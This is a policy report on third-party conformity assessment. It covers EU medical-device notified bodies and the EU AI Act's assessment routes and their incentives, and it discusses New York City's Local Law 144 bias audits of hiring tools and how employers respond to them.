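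That day TÜV-Verband, the trade association for Germany's testing companies, warned of safety gaps. Its *Medizinprodukte* opposes reducing the number of independent checks and instead proposes lighter, cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. The association's members sell these checks, so it has an interest in keeping them. Its proposal also has a weakness, because PIP might have qualified for lighter checks after eight visits that aroused no suspicion. A good record is useful evidence only if it includes unannounced visits.

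### What this means for medical AI

Medical AI already goes through this system. EU law treats some software as a medical device, and notified bodies assess medium- and high-risk devices, so a program that looks for tumors in scans normally needs a certificate from one of these bodies.

The waiting times are a bigger problem for software than for hip replacements because, as with the hiring tool, the developer may have replaced the version under review before the certificate arrives. Hospitals would then have to use the outdated one. Significant changes to a certified device can also need approval. A developer that finds a modest safety flaw might leave it in place until the next big update, because fixing it sooner would mean another application.

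On the other hand, the kind of switch that PIP made should be easier to catch in software. A notified body could compute a digital fingerprint of the program it assessed and compare it with the fingerprint of the program running in a hospital. If the two match, the hospital has the certified version. If the program runs on the developer's own servers, the assessor would need access to them, and an announced visit would again give the developer time to swap the certified version back in. A matching fingerprint also does not show that the program works well on that hospital's patients.

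The Commission also wants the reform to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, so that manufacturers face a single set of requirements. According to the Council of the European Union, several governments support this, but some want to strengthen the plan for adding AI requirements to the medical rules. If the AI Act's requirements stop applying before anyone has written replacements, notified bodies will have less to check AI against. TÜV-Verband has warned that the member states' position would lower safety requirements for AI.

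### Repaired trust or rationed assessment

Supporters of the 2017 regulation see it as a necessary repair. *S&Ds*, a statement by the center-left S&D Group in the European Parliament, says the regulation guarantees patients access to safe, high-quality devices. It calls for a proper impact assessment before any revision. The Commission did not think one was necessary for its proposal, because the main features of the system would stay the same. Critics say the 2017 regulation made assessment scarce. MedTech Europe, an industry association, argues in *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) that slow and unpredictable assessments hurt patients' access to devices and Europe's appeal to investors.

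The regulation's costs are easier to document than its benefits. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) finds that patients have benefited from stronger safety requirements and oversight, but that compliance costs are disproportionate and fall hardest on smaller companies and makers of niche devices. It is hard to tell whether the stronger requirements have reduced injuries, because the EU had no consolidated statistics on device safety before the regulation and the pandemic disrupted the comparison further. The evidence therefore doesn't support a claim that the regulation guarantees safer devices, but the missing data doesn't show that it failed to make them safer either. There is a similar gap on trust, since the speed of certification is a poor measure of whether patients and doctors believe in the certificates.

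The reform's parts should probably be judged separately. Unannounced visits with product tests directly address the failure at PIP, and at one visit every five years they take little of an assessor's time, so cutting them to shorten the queue would be a mistake. The queue seems to come mostly from requiring every notified body to requalify and then having the successful ones recertify devices already on sale, with more evidence than before. The EU could have started with the riskiest devices and set deadlines for the rest once it knew how many assessors it had. Repeated extensions eventually led to a similar arrangement, but they gave manufacturers little certainty and may have rewarded those that waited.

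Governments planning AI audits can avoid the measurement problem at fairly low cost by starting to record incidents consistently before the audits begin. Without those records, they will be able to count certificates and measure waiting times, as the EU can, but they won't be able to measure how much harm the audits prevented.

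## The EU AI Act: when an outside assessor is required and who may act as one

The European Union's AI Act uses the same system of harmonized standards, certificates and outside assessors (called notified bodies) as EU medical-device law, but it requires an outside assessment far less often. Most developers of high-risk AI will assess their own systems. A notified body is required only for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for AI in certain products whose own safety laws already require one. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so most claims about their effects are predictions based on its text.

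### How the Act decides who does the assessment

The Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which existing EU product law already requires a third-party assessment. It is also high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including uses in biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

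Article 43 then determines who does the work:

| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the developer has fully applied harmonized standards | Software that looks for banned fans in a stadium crowd | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometrics, in all other cases | The same software before any standards exist | A notified body |
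| Any other use listed in Annex III | The hiring tool from earlier sections | The developer |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, lift or toy | A program that finds tumors in scans | Whoever the product's own law requires |

Common specifications, which the EU itself can write if standards are missing, have the same effect as standards. If a system is on the list and also part of a regulated product, the product law's procedure takes priority.

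Sector-specific laws govern cars and aircraft, and Article 43 does not apply to them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved machinery into this group. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by August 2028.

When police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public body acts as the notified body (Zenner, 2024). This is the market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale. It doesn't depend on clients for business, but it has a conflict of interest because it also polices the systems it assesses. British ministers wanted to avoid the same conflict after the Grenfell Tower fire.

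### Self-assessment and outside assessment compared

Annex VI of the Act describes self-assessment, in which the developer checks its own technical documentation and quality system. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the developer has to assess the quality system only once.

Under Annex VII, a notified body makes these checks and then keeps returning to audit the quality system, including how the developer monitors the AI in use. It can also run further tests on the AI itself. Winau and colleagues, who analysed the 2021 draft, write that the body must also examine every planned change to the quality system or the AI.

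The return visits could matter more than the first assessment. Suppose the hiring tool recommends 40 of every 100 qualified men and 38 of every 100 qualified women, which meets the 90% requirement from the first section. The developer then retrains it every month on recruiters' past choices, and after a year the figure for women has fallen to 33. The law requires the developer to monitor the tool, so it may notice and fix the problem. But the tool falls under Annex VI, so no outside assessor would check whether the developer had done so.

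### AI inside regulated products

The route for regulated products is harder to follow, because the Act requires manufacturers to follow the procedures in about a dozen other laws. Jacobs and colleagues at the German accreditation body mapped all of them. Most of these laws use procedures from a standard set of eight that the EU set out in 2008. In one common combination, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer alone then ensures that the rest of its production matches.

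This may be enough for a safety helmet, because every helmet should match the specimen and not change, but it is a poor fit for AI that keeps learning after sale. Jacobs and colleagues found that several of the procedures include no audit of the manufacturer's quality system. They argue that a one-time inspection of a system that changes, or whose behavior is hard to predict, is inconclusive unless somebody also checks how the company deals with surprises.

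The European Commission had apparently noticed the problem, and its proposal to amend the Act added an audit of the quality system but dropped the requirement to check the AI's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some products could then pass based on their manufacturer's procedures alone, without anyone outside the company testing the AI.

The text agreed by the European Parliament and Council requires both checks and continuing surveillance of the quality system. This answers the criticism for products that go to a notified body.

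Not all high-risk products need an outside assessor. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonized standards, as with certain toys and boats. The amended Act keeps this option, but the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Those standards were still unfinished when Jacobs and colleagues wrote. Until they or common specifications exist, manufacturers cannot use the option for high-risk AI.

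It was also unclear whether such products are high-risk, since their manufacturers can avoid a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argue that they are, because the rule on AI standards would otherwise have no purpose. The amended Act seems to support this view, since its explanatory text describes manufacturers who use the standards option for products containing "high-risk" AI.

Another gap concerns custom-made medical devices, which are made for one particular patient. Medical-device law exempts most of them from third-party assessment, even when the risk is high. AI in the exempt devices is therefore not high-risk under the Act, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply either. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs a treatment decision, where a mistake could kill the patient. They think legislators probably overlooked this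 and call for an urgent correction, which the 2026 amendments did not make.

An assessor may also need information that its client does not have. If a manufacturer builds a device on another company's general-purpose model, only that company knows how it trained the model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Since the amendments, a company that breaks this rule can be fined. This should help notified bodies, though a small device manufacturer may have little bargaining power with a large AI company.

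### How a company becomes a notified body

A testing company that wants to assess AI under the Act applies to the notifying authority in its own country, which appoints and monitors assessors. Under Article 29, the application must describe the assessments the company wants to carry out and the types of AI it claims to be competent to assess. If the company has an accreditation certificate, it must include it. Otherwise, it can send other evidence of its competence.

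The outside assessor, called a notified body, must be competent, independent and free of conflicts of interest. DATUREX's *Recital 126*, a reprint of part of the Act's explanatory text, adds suitable cybersecurity, which makes sense because a notified body may hold confidential details of many competing systems. The draft that Winau and colleagues studied also required the assessor to have liability insurance and its own quality management system.

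The Act does not name an accreditation standard for assessors under Annex VII. The association of European accreditors recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, because Annex VII covers technical documentation as well as management systems. This recommendation is not binding. For some procedures in product law, the association prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for auditors of management systems, but also expects the auditors to know the product.

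Jacobs and colleagues think these requirements suit AI well. Their employer accredits assessors, so they are not neutral, but they are critical enough of the rest of the Act that their approval deserves some weight. Still, an assessor could have excellent procedures for certifying products without employing anyone who understands neural networks.

A new list of codes is meant to deal with this. When a country notifies the Commission and the other member states of an assessor, it must now state which codes the assessor is competent for. The list has 11 codes for types of regulated product, three for types of biometric system and eight for AI technologies. To assess the program that finds tumors, a notified body would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for machine learning on images and video. A body with only the code for structured data, such as tables of blood-test results,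 could not assess it.

The codes are much less precise for newer technology. Five codes cover conventional machine learning, but a single code covers all generative AI and every system based on a general-purpose model. Another covers other emerging technologies, including AI agents. An assessor that understands image generators could therefore receive the same code as one that understands chatbots. National authorities will need information other than the codes to tell the two apart, at least until the Commission uses its power to revise the list.

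Under the draft rules that Winau and colleagues describe, the notifying authority must investigate if it suspects that a notified body no longer meets the requirements, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's status. The Commission can also investigate. These investigations start from a suspicion, unlike the back-checks in Gujarat, which covered a random sample of readings. A careless assessor could therefore go unnoticed for a long time if its mistakes never reach the news.

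### Whether there will be enough assessors in time

The European Parliament and Council postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. They blamed late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

They also made it easier for existing assessors to move into AI. Where product law provides for it, a body can apply for designation under that law and the AI Act at the same time, and a body that works under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can assess the AI inside them without a separate designation if their authority has checked that they meet certain requirements. But they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

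The Act is less clear about what happens after that date. Its new text sets a deadline for applying, but its explanatory text describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from July 27, 2026. If the power ends then, a body still waiting for designation would have to stop assessing AI in January 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin and probably when demand is highest. The Commission could avoid this by confirming that a body may continue while its application is pending.

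Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that designation may not begin until early 2027. If it begins in March and takes six months, manufacturers would have about 11 months to get their AI assessed before August 2028, less time than a new medical-device certificate usually takes. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were also late to appoint the authorities that designate assessors. The temporary power for existing bodies should ease the shortage, but another postponement would not be surprising.

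The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and what each may assess, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*. Accreditations are a poor substitute for this list when judging how many assessors are available, because a member state must still designate an accredited company before it can act as a notified body. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*, for example, describes the testing company DEKRA as the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems, but DEKRA would also need this designation.

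Demand for assessors of biometric systems is also uncertain. Once standards exist, a developer that fully applies them can assess its own system instead of using a notified body. A testing company that hires ten biometrics experts in 2027 could lose most of its clients to self-assessment by 2029. Some testing companies may decide the investment is too risky, which would leave fewer assessors for the developers that still need one.

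### What the rules reward

The main rules do not apply yet, so there is no record of how companies respond to them. But the text of the law makes some responses likely.

#### Staying out of the high-risk category

AI in a product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or a product in its own right. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and the provider decides that purpose. AI used only for things like convenience, efficiency or performance does not have a safety function.

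A lift manufacturer might therefore describe the AI that controls the lift doors as a way to shorten waiting times. The AI should still count as a safety component if its failure could cause the doors to injure someone, because the amended Act's definition includes any component whose failure would endanger health or safety. But the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a failure would be dangerous, and a regulator may never review that judgment.

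The manufacturer could also add a simple sensor that always stops the doors when someone is in the way, and leave the AI to decide only how long they stay open. This would also take the AI out of the high-risk category, and passengers would probably be safer. So a fall in the number of high-risk products would not by itself show that manufacturers are abusing the definition. Regulators would have to check whether the products had changed or only their descriptions.

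Developers of systems on the Annex III list have a similar incentive to claim an exemption. The developer of the hiring tool could say that the tool only sorts applications into folders for a recruiter to read. A developer that claims the exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, so a regulator can at least find the system and ask questions. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but reduced the information developers have to provide.

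#### Leaving the product alone

A substantial modification to a high-risk system triggers a new conformity assessment. Suppose a developer could make its face recognition software more accurate for people with dark skin. The change would be worth €200,000 to the people the software scans but bring the developer only €30,000 in extra sales. If the change counted as a substantial modification and the new assessment cost €50,000, the developer would lose money by making the improvement, even though society would gain.

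The Act reduces this problem for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This helps with routine retraining, but not with fixes for flaws found after that assessment, which the developer could not have planned.

Developers have a stronger reason to avoid changing systems that are already on the market. If a developer sells one unit before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without an assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company could sell its first stadium system in November 2027 and a thousand more over the following years without an assessment, while a competitor that launched the same product in January 2028 would need one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not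 changed.

This gives developers a reason to release products early and then avoid changing them. The effect may not last long, because AI is improving so quickly that few customers will want to buy a 2027 system in 2030. It could last longer for AI in lifts or medical equipment, which customers replace less often.

### A model of careful and careless assessors

Winau and colleagues use game theory to ask whether careful assessors can survive in a competitive market. In their model, some developers always follow the rules and others do so only when it is profitable. Some assessors do the work properly, and others take the fee and issue a "courtesy certificate". Buyers cannot tell which kind of developer or assessor they are dealing with.

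Let α be the share of developers that always follow the rules and β the share of assessors that are careful. If the other developers break the rules, the chance that a certified product complies is

β + (1 − β) × α

Suppose half of developers always follow the rules and the other half follow them only when their assessor is careful. If 80% of assessors are careful, a certified product has a 90% chance of complying. If only 20% are careful, the chance is 60%, only 10 points above the 50% for a product that nobody has assessed.

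When assessors compete on price, careless ones drive careful ones out of business. If a proper assessment costs €40,000 to produce and a certificate issued without one costs €5,000, careless assessors can always charge less. Once the careful assessors are gone, buyers can't learn anything from a certificate. An assessor without competitors could avoid this by charging a fee so high that only honest developers would find a certificate worth buying.

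Penalties can also keep careful assessors in business. A careless assessor gets into trouble only if the product breaks the rules and somebody finds out, so its expected penalty for each certificate is

(1 − α) × chance of detection × (damages + fines)

If half of products break the rules, the chance of detection is 2%, and damages and fines total €1 million, the expected penalty is €10,000, so an assessor that charges €20,000 for a courtesy certificate makes a profit. If the chance of detection rises to 10%, the expected penalty is €50,000 and the assessor loses money.

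Winau and colleagues conclude that damages work better when users can see that a product doesn't comply, and fines work better when they can't. Fines therefore suit biometric systems better, because people whose faces a camera scans will rarely know whether the software meets the Act's requirements. The final Act is stricter on this point than the draft they studied, allowing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for notified bodies that break their main duties. At €15 million, even a 2% chance of detection would produce an expected penalty of €150,000 in this example, if regulators were willing to impose such a large fine.

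Liability for damages can also push assessors towards leniency. An assessor that wrongly refuses a certificate may owe the developer its lost profits. If an assessor that wrongly grants one owes nothing to people harmed by the system, granting it is the safer choice, especially where the requirements are vague. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has accepted that patients harmed by a medical device can in principle sue a notified body in tort. Winau and colleagues think the same reasoning would apply to AI.

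The model leaves out two things that would make the problem worse. First, a developer that legally needs a certificate will pay for one even if nobody trusts it. In the model, a certificate is mainly a way to win buyers' trust, so an unreliable one eventually loses its value. Second, assessors can compete on leniency, as New York's car testers seem to have done, so fixing assessors' fees would not be enough.

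However, the model leaves out accreditors who visit assessors and assessors who turn down bad clients to protect their reputation. Both should help careful assessors survive, though neither prevented the failures at Grenfell.

### Critics of self-assessment and of paid assessors

Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* that self-assessment is too weak for uses such as hiring, education and policing, where mistakes can violate people's fundamental rights. They want the Commission to require outside audits for every use on the Annex III list. Article 43 allows the Commission to do this without a new law, by extending all or part of Annex VII to these uses.

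As evidence, Berendt and colleagues cite cases where outsiders exposed problems that internal checks had not disclosed. One is a welfare fraud detection system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. Another is a US lawsuit over Workday's hiring software, but this example is weaker than they suggest, because the court allowed a group claim for age discrimination to proceed without finding that the software discriminated. The Rotterdam case shows that internal checks can miss serious harm, but not that a paid assessor would have found it, since Berendt and colleagues credit journalists and civil society groups with discoveries of this kind.

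Two of the nine authors work for a TÜV company that could sell such audits. This is a reason to ask what the audits would cost, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Requiring them for every listed use at once could repeat the backlog in medical devices. The Commission could instead begin with one use, perhaps hiring, and require only regular outside audits of the developer's quality system. This would cover the period after the first assessment, when self-assessment is weakest, and would need fewer assessors.

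Some critics object that assessors work for the companies they assess, and more audits would not satisfy them. Berendt and colleagues acknowledge that some experts think an auditor with any financial tie to the company cannot be independent, while others accept paid auditors if somebody manages the conflicts of interest. Winau and colleagues give the usual defense of private assessors, that they may save public money and bring specialized expertise. Jacobs and colleagues add that the standards for assessors are sound. Even if both arguments are right, assessors still have an interest in keeping their clients.

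The 2026 amendments weaken that interest for one small group of systems. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI that is part of very large online platforms and search engines. When one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns it to a notified body and can take the job away immediately if the body does it badly. The developer still pays the body directly. Most of the systems affected will probably be biometric, because AI in regulated products generally stays with national authorities.

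The developer no longer chooses its assessor but still pays for the assessment. This is half of the Gujarat reform, and probably the more useful half. But the developer can still choose who provides its other services, and large testing companies sell many of them. A notified body that hopes to sell the developer cybersecurity tests or management certificates next year has a reason to be lenient now. To address this, the Commission could choose only bodies that agree not to take other work from the developer for a few years.

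## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools: how employers responded to an audit rule

Unlike the EU's AI Act, which has developers assess their own hiring tools, New York City requires an outside check. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has measured the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Few employers have published a summary. It is hard to tell how many of the others are breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

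### Tools, auditors and penalties

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses AI or statistics to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion, if the output is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The council did not define that phrase, so the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined it in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Under that rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

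An employer that weights the tool's score at 40%, an interview at 30% and a work sample at 30% therefore needs an audit. If it weights all three equally, it can argue that it doesn't need one, even though the tool and the applicants are the same.

The duty falls on the employer, not the vendor that built the tool. The employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

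The rules bar an auditor only if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if during the audit it works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The city does not approve or accredit auditors, and the audited side chooses and pays them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) places that arrangement in the second-highest of four grades of independence. Even Gujarat's old system was stricter in some ways, because it had recertification and limits on repeat audits.

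The law sets no pass mark for the audit. According to the city's guidance for employers, it also doesn't require them to take any specific action based on the results, although other laws still forbid discrimination. An employer that uses a tool without a valid audit faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

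### The impact ratio and what it can hide

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

The 90% requirement for the hiring tool in the first section, for example, is a minimum impact ratio of 0.90. US employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that a lower ratio is a reason to look more closely, but a ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer has discriminated. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but doesn't mention the 0.8 threshold.

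Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a problem that the broader categories miss. In one of the city's examples, the ratio for women as a whole is 0.82, just above the threshold, but the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so one or two different scores would change the result a lot. For this reason, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and still publish the group's numbers. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted about 20% of impact ratios on these grounds, mostly for indigenous groups. These omissions are statistically reasonable, but they mean that the audits provide the least information about some of the groups that employers rarely see.

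For tools that only give scores, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, even if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem in another way:

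| Data used | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| All other employers | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

The rules allow the first employer to publish the 0.96. An employer may rely on an audit that includes other employers' data if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before, even if the employers used the tool for different types of jobs. An employer with enough data for its own audit can still choose the pooled one. The summary must give the source of the data, so a careful reader could learn that it came from several employers, but it doesn't have to show each employer's results.

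Pooling employers' data can also produce a disparity that no single employer has. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to one employer, which selects half of each group, and 200 men and 800 women apply to another, which selects a tenth of each. In the pooled data, the tool selects 420 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.43.

Allowing pooling makes sense because many employers hire too few people to produce a meaningful ratio. The city could keep pooling but require any employer with enough data to publish its own ratio next to the pooled one.

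### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

The best evidence on how employers responded comes from Wright and colleagues, who had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each website, as a determined job seeker might. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

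The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. But other searches found similarly few audits. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found results from five companies soon after enforcement began. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced tracker had recorded 25 audits, two of which the companies had later removed.

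It would be wrong to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Any of the following employers could have a website without an audit report that an applicant can find:

| The employer's situation | Is it breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use an automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one, but gives the score less weight than the interview and never lets it overrule a recruiter | No |
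| It uses a covered tool and has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It wrongly believes that its tool isn't covered | Yes |
| It already uses a covered tool while it looks for an auditor | Yes |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes |
| It posted the audit on an obscure page | Probably, since the rules require a clear and conspicuous place |

Wright and colleagues, who list most of these possibilities, use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing published and can't tell whether the law applies. The number of employers that use a covered tool is unknown. If only 20 of the 267 employers with New York jobs did, 14 audit reports would mean that 70% of them had published, compared with 7% if 200 did.

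To learn more, the researchers contacted the employers through emails from the consumer group Consumer Reports. Only 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Some may have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check, and an employer with something to hide would have given the same answer.

### The employer's choices

An employer that uses an automated tool and would rather not publish an audit has three main ways to avoid it.

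The easiest response is for an employer to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. To justify this, the employer could give human judgment more weight in hiring, which might be just what the city wanted, or it could change only how it describes its hiring. Outsiders can't tell which it did, because whether the law applies depends on how the employer uses the software, not on the software itself. The EU's AI Act also lets developers claim an exemption, but it requires them to register and document their reasoning, whereas New York employers who decide they are exempt don't have to tell anyone.

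The second option is to commission an audit and keep the results private. This breaks the law, but it may be the safer choice for an employer with bad results. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year. Suppose an audit gives an impact ratio of 0.60, and the employer's lawyers think that publishing it would add 10 percentage points to the chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case. Publishing then has an expected cost of $500,000. If the city has a 2% chance of catching an employer that doesn't publish, the expected fine is at most about $11,000. The city would have to catch more than 90% of such employers before publishing became cheaper. An employer with a ratio of 0.98 would face much less legal risk from publishing.

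The published audits look consistent with these incentives. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 different reports, and only nine were below 0.8. They also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. In a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

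The published audits are therefore an unreliable guide to how fair hiring tools in New York are, though they don't prove that employers are hiding bad results. Vendors know about the 0.8 threshold and may have adjusted their tools to meet it, and pooling could have raised some of the ratios. The incentives here are the reverse of those behind the adverse selection described in the first section. An audit brings no certificate and may bring a lawsuit, so the employers with the best results have the least reason to hide them.

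An employer can also avoid learning its results by never commissioning an audit. That saves the auditor's fee and creates no evidence for a future plaintiff.

The third option is to stop using the tool. One of the employers that replied to the researchers had done this for its New York jobs but still used such tools elsewhere. Whether applicants are better off depends on who or what replaces the tool. Recruiters can be biased too, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure their impact ratios.

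### What auditors said about the audits

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) between July 2023 and January 2024. Interviews can show which problems occur but not how common they are. Some of the auditors with published reports also declined to take part.

Auditors often had trouble getting the data. The law binds employers, but vendors often hold the records, and some were reluctant to share them or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor.

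Auditors also had a lot of freedom to choose what to analyze. The city's guidance lets them limit the data to a particular region or period if the summary explains why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could very easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results", though auditors said they would never do this.

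Some demographic data was made up. The city forbids auditors to guess applicants' sex or race, but interviewees said they still did, often from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the US population is roughly half female. If an auditor applied that assumption to both the applicants and the people selected, the impact ratio would be 1.00 regardless of how the tool had treated men and women.

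Independence was weak in practice as well. Some employers had another department in the same company do the audit, reasoning that it counted as independent. The final rule seems to exclude this, because an auditor can't have an employment relationship with the employer. Some outside auditors audited existing clients or sold their clients advice on governing AI. Two interviewees said this advice was more lucrative than the audit.

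In the inequality from the Gujarat section, G is the future business an auditor can win by being lenient, and advisory work raises it. An auditor might earn $20,000 from an audit and hope for $100,000 of consulting afterwards. Unlike the Italian accreditor's rules, Local Law 144 does not ban auditors from selling advice, and its fines are aimed at employers rather than careless auditors. But an auditor has less reason to falsify a result when the client can legally use the tool whatever the result is. The pressure on the auditor comes from the client's fear of lawsuits, and the client can also respond to that fear by not publishing the audit.

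Back-checks would be unusually practical here because the audit is mostly arithmetic. The city could require auditors to keep their data, and could then recalculate the ratios for a random sample of audits and check where the records came from. This would catch a made-up gender breakdown, but not an employer that never commissioned an audit.

### The state's audit of the city

The city relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants who don't know that an employer used a hiring tool are unlikely to complain. In September 2024, a spokesperson for the enforcement agency told Columbia News Service that the agency had received no complaints.

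New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints and reviewed companies. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

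State auditors found far more potential violations than the city did among the same 32 companies, so better reviews could have uncovered more even under the existing rules. The law's vague coverage was therefore only part of the problem. The sample is too small to give a rate for the whole city.

The city committed to adopting most of the 13 recommendations. In 2026 Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the enforcement agency. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a tougher approach to enforcement in general.

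Revising the rules on hiring tools does not seem to be a priority. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned rules for the year to June 2027 on subjects such as horse-drawn cabs and hidden fees, but none on hiring tools. The agenda doesn't show whether enforcement has improved, because the agency could improve its reviews without a new rule. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including those for employment decisions, affect employees. In August 2026, a Washington Legal Foundation legal briefing (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the main development under the city's law.

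### Whether the law was worth having

The city has defended some of the law's looseness as deliberate. Its guidance says that it set no requirements for test data, which auditors can use when real hiring data is scarce, in order to allow flexibility and let best practices develop. Regulating employers rather than vendors was also practical, since most vendors are probably based outside the city's jurisdiction. Civil society groups warned that employers would use the "substantially assist" test to escape the law, while hiring platforms and vendors complained that the proposed rules were too broad and burdensome.

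Some auditors defended the law as a first attempt. One compared it to the first pancake, which is always pretty awful but makes the later ones possible. Others told Groves and colleagues that the audits had led clients to document their AI systems and had given more staff a say in how the company used AI. Wright and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the law, think its most likely benefit is making employers measure their tools' results and ask whether they need the tools at all.

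These benefits are plausible, but they depend on employers taking part, and the law gives the employers with the worst tools the strongest reasons not to. Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. That seems right about the audits, but the published data can't be used to determine whether the law reduced discrimination.

Both research teams call for a central public collection of audit reports. Wright and colleagues would also require an audit of any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer used it. This would remove the easiest way for employers to avoid an audit, but it would also cover tools that hardly affect decisions.

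A cheaper first step would be to require every sizeable employer to file one of three statements: that it uses no such tool, that it uses one but considers it exempt, with the reason, or that it uses a covered tool and has published the audit. The city could then check a random sample of the statements. An employer could still lie, but failing to file would be a violation that anyone could see.

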